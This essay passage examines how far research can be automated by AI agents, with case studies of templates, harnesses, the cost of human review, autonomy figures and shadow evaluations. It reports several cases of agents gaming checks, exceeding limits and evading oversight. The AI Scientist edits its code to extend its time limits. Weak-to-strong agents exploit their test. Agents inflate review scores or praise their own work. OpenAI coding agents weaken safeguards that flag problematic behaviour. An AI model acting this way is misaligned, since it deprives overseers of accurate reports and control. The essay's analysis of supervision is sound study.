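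Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop with an acceptance rate of about 70%, and one scored high enough for acceptance. The supplement reports that, before submission, people chose three of the 161 ideas the system generated, then kept the best experiment and write-up for each idea from 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. Nobody edited the papers, and the developers point out that the same papers would have existed without the selection, among many worse ones. They were testing whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, so the experiment doesn't show how often it does. When they examined the code behind the successful paper, they found that about 57% of its test data overlapped with its training data.

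The developers compared the two versions more directly in a note published with the code, and lovkush's *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* quotes the note in full. The developers wrote that the second version does not necessarily write better papers, especially where a strong template exists. They attributed the first version's high success rates to its well-defined templates and described the second as taking a "broader, more exploratory approach with lower success rates", but gave no figures. lovkush also found that the second version's instructions for generating ideas still referred to a supplied codebase. The examples contained generic code for loading data and training a network, so people seem to have supplied less specific code rather than none.

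A later system went back to a more specific starting point. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, gave agents one published paper with its text files and code. The agents had to identify a limitation of the paper's method, propose an improvement and keep experimenting until they beat the original results. An automated reviewer gave their papers an average of 5.75, compared with 3.30 for the first AI Scientist and 2.75 for the second.

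Miyai and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the clearer goal and the real code. But their system also used Claude Code, a much stronger coding agent than the earlier systems had, so that starting material may not explain most of the gain. They also warn that a system can learn to raise its review scores without doing better research. Still, the version without templates scored no better than the one with them, which is consistent with the developers' note.

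Better models improve the papers that The AI Scientist writes. Lu and colleagues ran the system with models released over about two years, sometimes with templates and sometimes without, and the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in the papers' automated scores. A newer model can therefore make up for some of what a template provides, but probably not all of it.

### What a stronger model still has to be told

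The templates gave the agent a topic, a baseline and a measure of success, along with working code to make up for its weakness as a programmer. An agent that programs better can write the code itself, but it can't tell from programming skill alone what a laboratory wants to study or which improvement would matter to the laboratory.

One way to separate the two is to ask what an excellent researcher joining the project today would need to be told. They would still have to ask about the purpose, the budget, any known faults in the data and what counts as a result, but they would not need instructions to find the right file before looking for the right function. The cases fit this distinction fairly well, with some exceptions.

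| Structure | What it provided | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | A remedy for finishing too soon | Dropped for Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Coherence over a long build | Dropped for Opus 4.6 |
| Steps from file to function to line | Less text to search at once | Dropped in *Nemotron-Cascade* |
| Research templates | Working code, a baseline and a measure of success | Dropped in the second AI Scientist, with lower success rates |
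| Planner | A fuller specification | Kept for Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | Tests of the finished application | Kept for Opus 4.6, with fewer tests during the build |

The planner is an exception because it started from the same prompt as the generator and had no extra information about what the user wanted. It compensated for the generator's tendency to build too little, and it may be unnecessary with a later model. It also replaced the detailed specification that users of the earlier harness had to write. This worked because many different sets of features would make a good demonstration. A research project has less room for invention. If a hospital asks for a study of a drug, a model can write a thorough plan to test whether the drug works when the hospital needs to know whether it is worth the price.

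The evaluator had both functions. Agents tend to praise their own work, and even a separate evaluator at first identified real faults and then approved the work anyway. A better model might not do this. But the engineer also defined what a good result looks like. The evaluator's criteria built on earlier work on web design, in which the engineer wrote four criteria and used scored examples to adjust the evaluator until its judgement matched their own. A stronger model would still need to learn those preferences from someone. Vague criteria can have side effects. When the criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", the designs started to look alike.

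With stronger models, Jr. AI Scientist may also need less starting material. Miyai and colleagues chose the baseline papers and prepared the code because agents could not yet reliably reproduce published results. Once agents can, a person may only need to name the paper, or describe the problem well enough for the agent to find a suitable one.

Limits on what an agent may do, by contrast, can become more important as models improve. When some of its experiments ran out of time, The AI Scientist tried to change the code to extend the time limit. A stronger agent could find more ways around such a limit, so the harness has to enforce it from outside. *Scaling Managed Agents* applies this reasoning to passwords and access keys. Giving an agent a key with narrow permissions assumes that it can't do much harm with that key, and that assumption becomes less safe as the model gets more capable.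 Anthropic therefore keeps the keys where code written by the agent can't reach them.

People who write assignments can prepare for these changes by keeping instructions about method separate from the purpose, the limits and the acceptance test. When a new model arrives, they can delete the method instructions one at a time and rerun a few finished projects with known correct results. Some of these instructions may already be doing harm, as the prescribed workflow did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

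## Human time and the goal of full autonomy

As models improve, people can delete more of their instructions, until an agent needs only a goal. The agent would then have full autonomy, taking a project from question to finished result with no human decisions in between. People who want to reach that point see every human-written assignment and human approval step as a temporary burden.

### Targets for an automated researcher

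OpenAI has set target dates for its version of the goal. In a livestream in autumn 2025, according to The Information, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, announced that the company had met the first target. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 target is an automated AI researcher, but OpenAI wants this system to work under human supervision too, so neither target amounts to full autonomy.

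The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, comes closer to full autonomy because it covers the whole process from idea to reviewed manuscript. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, points out that in the demonstrations people still chose which area of machine learning to work in and which results to show.

King led the work on Adam, an early robot scientist that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own laboratory equipment. His larger goal is that of the Nobel Turing Challenge, to develop AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. He thinks progress is ahead of schedule.

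The first argument for autonomy is speed and scale. King argues that science must become much more productive to deal with problems such as antimicrobial resistance and food insecurity, and that only AI can make it so. Machines could make research faster, cheaper and easier to reproduce. Thousands of them could work on one problem, even one too complicated for people to investigate unaided. OpenAI says an automated researcher could work on AI safety as well as on more capable models, although the company doesn't yet know how to get all the way to self-improving AI safely.

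If people screen agents' ideas before any are tested, they may also reject some that would work. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, several of the agents' successful methods came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Unpromising ideas are easy to try when an agent does the work, so there is less reason to filter them in advance.

### The price of five human hours

Suppose a project takes 45 hours, with 40 hours of agent work and five hours of human work that can't overlap. If the agents become ten times faster, their part shrinks to four hours but the human part still takes five, so the whole project takes nine hours and is only five times faster.

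With A hours of agent work, H hours of human work, and agents that become s times faster, the speed-up is

(A + H) / (A/s + H)

This is Amdahl's law. However fast the agents get, the speed-up stays below 1 + A/H, which is nine in this example. Cutting the human work to two and a half hours would raise the limit to 17.

The calculation assumes that the person is free whenever an agent needs them. If the five hours are split into five one-hour reviews, and the agents wait eight hours for each review to start, the project takes 85 hours. Making the agents ten times faster only cuts this to 49 hours. The agents can work on something else while they wait, so the delays affect a laboratory's total output less than they affect one urgent project. But someone who works 40 hours a week and spends five of them on each project can handle only eight projects a week, no matter how fast the agents are.

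Human time can still save more time than it takes by preventing failures. Suppose the five hours raise the chance of a correct result from 35% to 80%, the same improvement that checks produced in the earlier ten-piece example. Suppose also that a program can recognise a correct result at once, and that the whole project starts again after every failure. The table shows the average time until a correct result.

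| Speed of the agents | One attempt with people | Correct result with people | Correct result without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 45 hours | 56 hours | 114 hours |
| 2 times faster | 25 hours | 31 hours | 57 hours |
| 10 times faster | 9 hours | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 times faster | 5.4 hours | 6.8 hours | 1.1 hours |

At the current speed, human involvement halves the time. Once agents are ten times faster, it makes no difference. At a hundred times the current speed, it only slows the work, because the agents could fail and start again a dozen times in five hours.

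This changes if only a person can tell whether a result is correct. Agents working alone finish nearly three projects, on average, for each correct result, and someone has to judge them all. If judging takes more than about four hours per project, the five hours of earlier human work save time even if the agents' work takes none. The time argument for full autonomy is therefore strong where a program can test the result, as in much of mathematics, and weak where an expert has to spend a day judging each paper.

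As agents get faster, the work that still needs people becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Checking results may be one of these tasks, even in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made further corrections later that month.

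### How much agents finish alone

In November, OpenAI published newer figures on its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI reports its main estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

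If the typical tasks in these two groups take three and six hours, the half-life formula gives time horizons of about 2.7 and 4 hours, far below METR's 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The two groups also don't fit a single constant failure rate, under which an agent that succeeds 46% of the time at three hours would succeed only 21% at six. Researchers may be giving agents only the long tasks that agents are suited to. OpenAI warns that researchers changed what they delegated between March and October, so better choices of task could explain part of the improvement.

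Success rates also differ widely from the average depending on the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October agents succeeded alone in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. A team would learn more from its own success rates for each kind of work than from an overall figure.

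OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. Some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many successes depended on human help. It does show that researchers commonly correct agents during the work, which is different from dividing the project in advance or approving the results at the end.

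Anthropic describes a similar mixture. The Rundown AI reports that the company estimates Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, still under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the estimate came from Claude. Both companies report on themselves and measure different things, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

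The source of the ideas is harder to measure. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

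### Two research questions left unanswered

Company figures mostly cover tasks within a larger project that people direct. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on whole projects, using a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer. The people who wrote the paper then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

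The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about finding a way to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model was built to handle. For each paper's question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, computing time for experiments and web access.

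The agents did all the engineering, and the only technical problem people had to solve was a bug in the harness. Before the results, nine of eleven project collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

But neither agent made much progress on its question. The personas paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other paper scored 1. The agents had started with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and wrote as if no such signal could work. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls.

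More automated checking did not fix this. The agents' own reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of reconsidering the design.

A person who read the experiment log after the first day could have told the agents that their tests were too small to reject anything. That might take an hour, far less than writing six assignments, but the researchers did not try it. The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in a different harness, nearly all the same failures appeared.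 They have not yet published results for the stronger models released since.

Agents have done much better when people defined in advance what would count as an answer. The weak-to-strong agents had a score to improve, and an agent working on a theorem has to produce a valid proof. The persona question had no such test, so the agent had to judge for itself how much evidence was enough, and it judged poorly.

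### Reasons that remain when agents succeed

Even if agents were so reliable that people never needed to intervene, many scientists would still want to stay in charge. In November 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit institute that builds AI models and research tools, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which describes interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Besides correct answers, the interviewees wanted to know how an agent had reached them, whether it had protected confidential data, and who would take responsibility for the result.

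Accountability is the simplest of these reasons. A scientist who publishes a false finding can lose their job or reputation, but an agent has no job or reputation to lose. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect agents to take over large-scale exploration and execution but see people as central to accountability and to framing the problem. But accountability alone doesn't require a person to design the sub-tasks. A person could take responsibility for a fully autonomous project, as a company does for its products, if they can check whether the result is sound.

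Researchers need to be more involved if they are to understand the work. An early-career biologist interviewed by Ai2 deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another interviewee asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it. Learning also affects long-term reliability, because if nobody in a field learns to analyse data, the field will eventually lose the ability to tell whether an agent's analysis is wrong.

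Some faults also don't show in the result. A literature review can read well and cite real papers while leaving out the studies that contradict it. An agent can produce a correct analysis after opening files it had no permission to read. EconoTimes mentions a more serious case from October, when OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Checking whether the agents had completed their tasks might not have revealed this.

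*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), from the nonprofit research laboratory Ought, makes the general case for supervising AI systems step by step instead of optimising them only for their final results. Supervising the steps makes it possible to use AI on questions whose outcomes take years to appear or cannot be measured, such as long-range forecasts. It also reduces the danger that a system learns to score well on a measure without doing what people wanted, as the weak-to-strong agents did when they found ways to exploit their test.

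Dividing a project into pieces makes it easier to supervise an agent's process, but a person who checks only the table that a piece produced is still checking an outcome. To supervise the process, they would also need to see which data the agent excluded and what it tried before, and they can judge only steps they can follow. If an agent's reasoning becomes too advanced for that, people can insist on simpler steps and accept worse results, or rely on the outcome.

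Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, rejects the goal of autonomy altogether. Hosseini argues that claims that autonomy lowers costs tend to leave out the cost of developing the systems, overseeing them and redoing faulty work, and that claims that it will help with urgent problems overlook that a lack of knowledge is often not the obstacle. On climate change, for example, Hosseini thinks that people already have enough data and plans, and need policies. Hosseini proposes that scientists do the research and use AI to verify and strengthen it, reversing the usual arrangement in which humans stay in the loop to verify what AI produces.

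The point about costs is sound, and the earlier calculation is consistent with it wherever people have to judge the results. The argument about climate change does not apply to every field. For a disease with no known treatment, there is no existing plan to carry out, and faster research could save lives. The shadow evaluations give some support to Hosseini's alternative, since AI reviewers found many of the faults that experts found. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

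### When approval becomes a formality

All of these reasons depend on the person in charge looking at the work. According to The Rundown AI, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day supervising them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Not every hour needs supervision, and two agents may be doing the same job in different ways. Still, agent runtime per researcher had grown elevenfold, while the researcher's workday had stayed the same length.

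The person in the example handles eight projects a week and spends five hours on each. If faster agents deliver 80 projects a week and that person approves them all, each project gets 30 minutes, or six minutes for each of its five reviews. A named person still approves every project, but the approvals become weak evidence of the work's quality.

Anthropic describes a case in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Asking for approval is a useful check if the engineer examines the change. If they only read Claude's account of the test, the decision still rests on Claude's own judgement, though an outside observer would see the same approval.

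Letting a model give the approval can weaken a gate just as easily. The researchers who ran the shadow evaluations noticed in trial runs that agents committed to an approach too early. They added a rule that agents could not start writing for 48 hours, but a subagent could waive it by rating the exploration as sufficient, and the rule did not solve the problem.

Supporters of full autonomy can fairly argue that an empty approval is worse than none, because it takes time and makes people believe that someone has checked. That is a reason to have only as many gates as people have time for. A laboratory could keep two gates per project and give each one several hours, or approve fewer projects. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists already ration their attention in a similar way. They analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic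 scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and within the same kind of task they did so more often when the request demanded more scientific expertise.

### Who should choose the question

Fujimura's study tested what happens when people let an agent choose the research question. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, listed recent technologies, looked for problems outside computer science that they might help solve, and wrote at least a dozen possible questions. It discarded those that failed a set of checks, such as those whose answers followed from a definition. GPT-6 Astra criticised the five best, and the agent chose one, carried out the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent revised it.

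All five runs produced a finished paper. During the runs, the human only provided an access key and opened a terminal. In one study, the agent tested whether satellite data help match wetlands with similar water conditions. Its draft reported an improvement, although scrambled versions of the data had produced changes just as large. The reviewing model flagged this, as a human gate would have, and the agent withdrew the claim.

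The questions were the weak part. Two other models reviewed the final papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, with low marks for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the answer partly predictable from the study's design. Four of the five papers used the same new kind of satellite data. Agents had rejected many other questions because the data were hard to obtain or nobody could verify the answer, so they chose questions for which good public data already existed. According to King, people have the advantage in finding questions that are important and not merely tractable. No human expert has evaluated the five papers yet, and an expert may not agree with the models' reviews.

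Even in this study, a person chose the general area, and the choice had a large effect. Between development runs, Fujimura changed one or two sentences about the area.

| What the instructions said about the area | What the agents mostly studied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A probability problem, finished in 12 minutes |
| Computer science | Caches, coding tools and document retrieval |
| Computer science, for an audience of future AI research agents | The behaviour of language models and research practice |
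| Societal problems, using open data | Drinking water, wastewater and weather warnings |

These comparisons were not controlled, because other instructions and sometimes the model changed too, but the shift to societal problems was large. In an earlier run restricted to computer science, seven of the agent's 15 proposed questions were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, apparently because its own storage and computing time were limited. After Fujimura removed the restriction and added one sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 questions were about such problems.

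The scientists in Liao and colleagues' data divide the choice in the opposite way. When exploring possible directions, they often ask the AI to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific question, they typically supply it themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. They therefore make the decision themselves at the point where Fujimura's agents were weakest. Their habits may not be typical, because they had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers and the study comes from OpenAI.

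Choosing the question also takes a person little time. If a person spends one hour on it and agents do the other 40 hours of work, the maximum speed-up is 41 times, compared with nine times when people spend five hours. A person could save more time by choosing from the agent's list, as the lead researcher does at HLER's first gate. Fujimura's agents wrote 15 to 17 questions per run in about an hour, with a one-line reason for every score, and someone who knows the field could read such a list in a few minutes.

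People are not reliable judges of which research will succeed, as the disagreement among the experts in *TASTE* showed. But choosing a question also depends on what people need to know. A town worried about its drinking water and a company that wants faster caches can both be right about their needs, and an agent can't work out from public data which of them it should serve.
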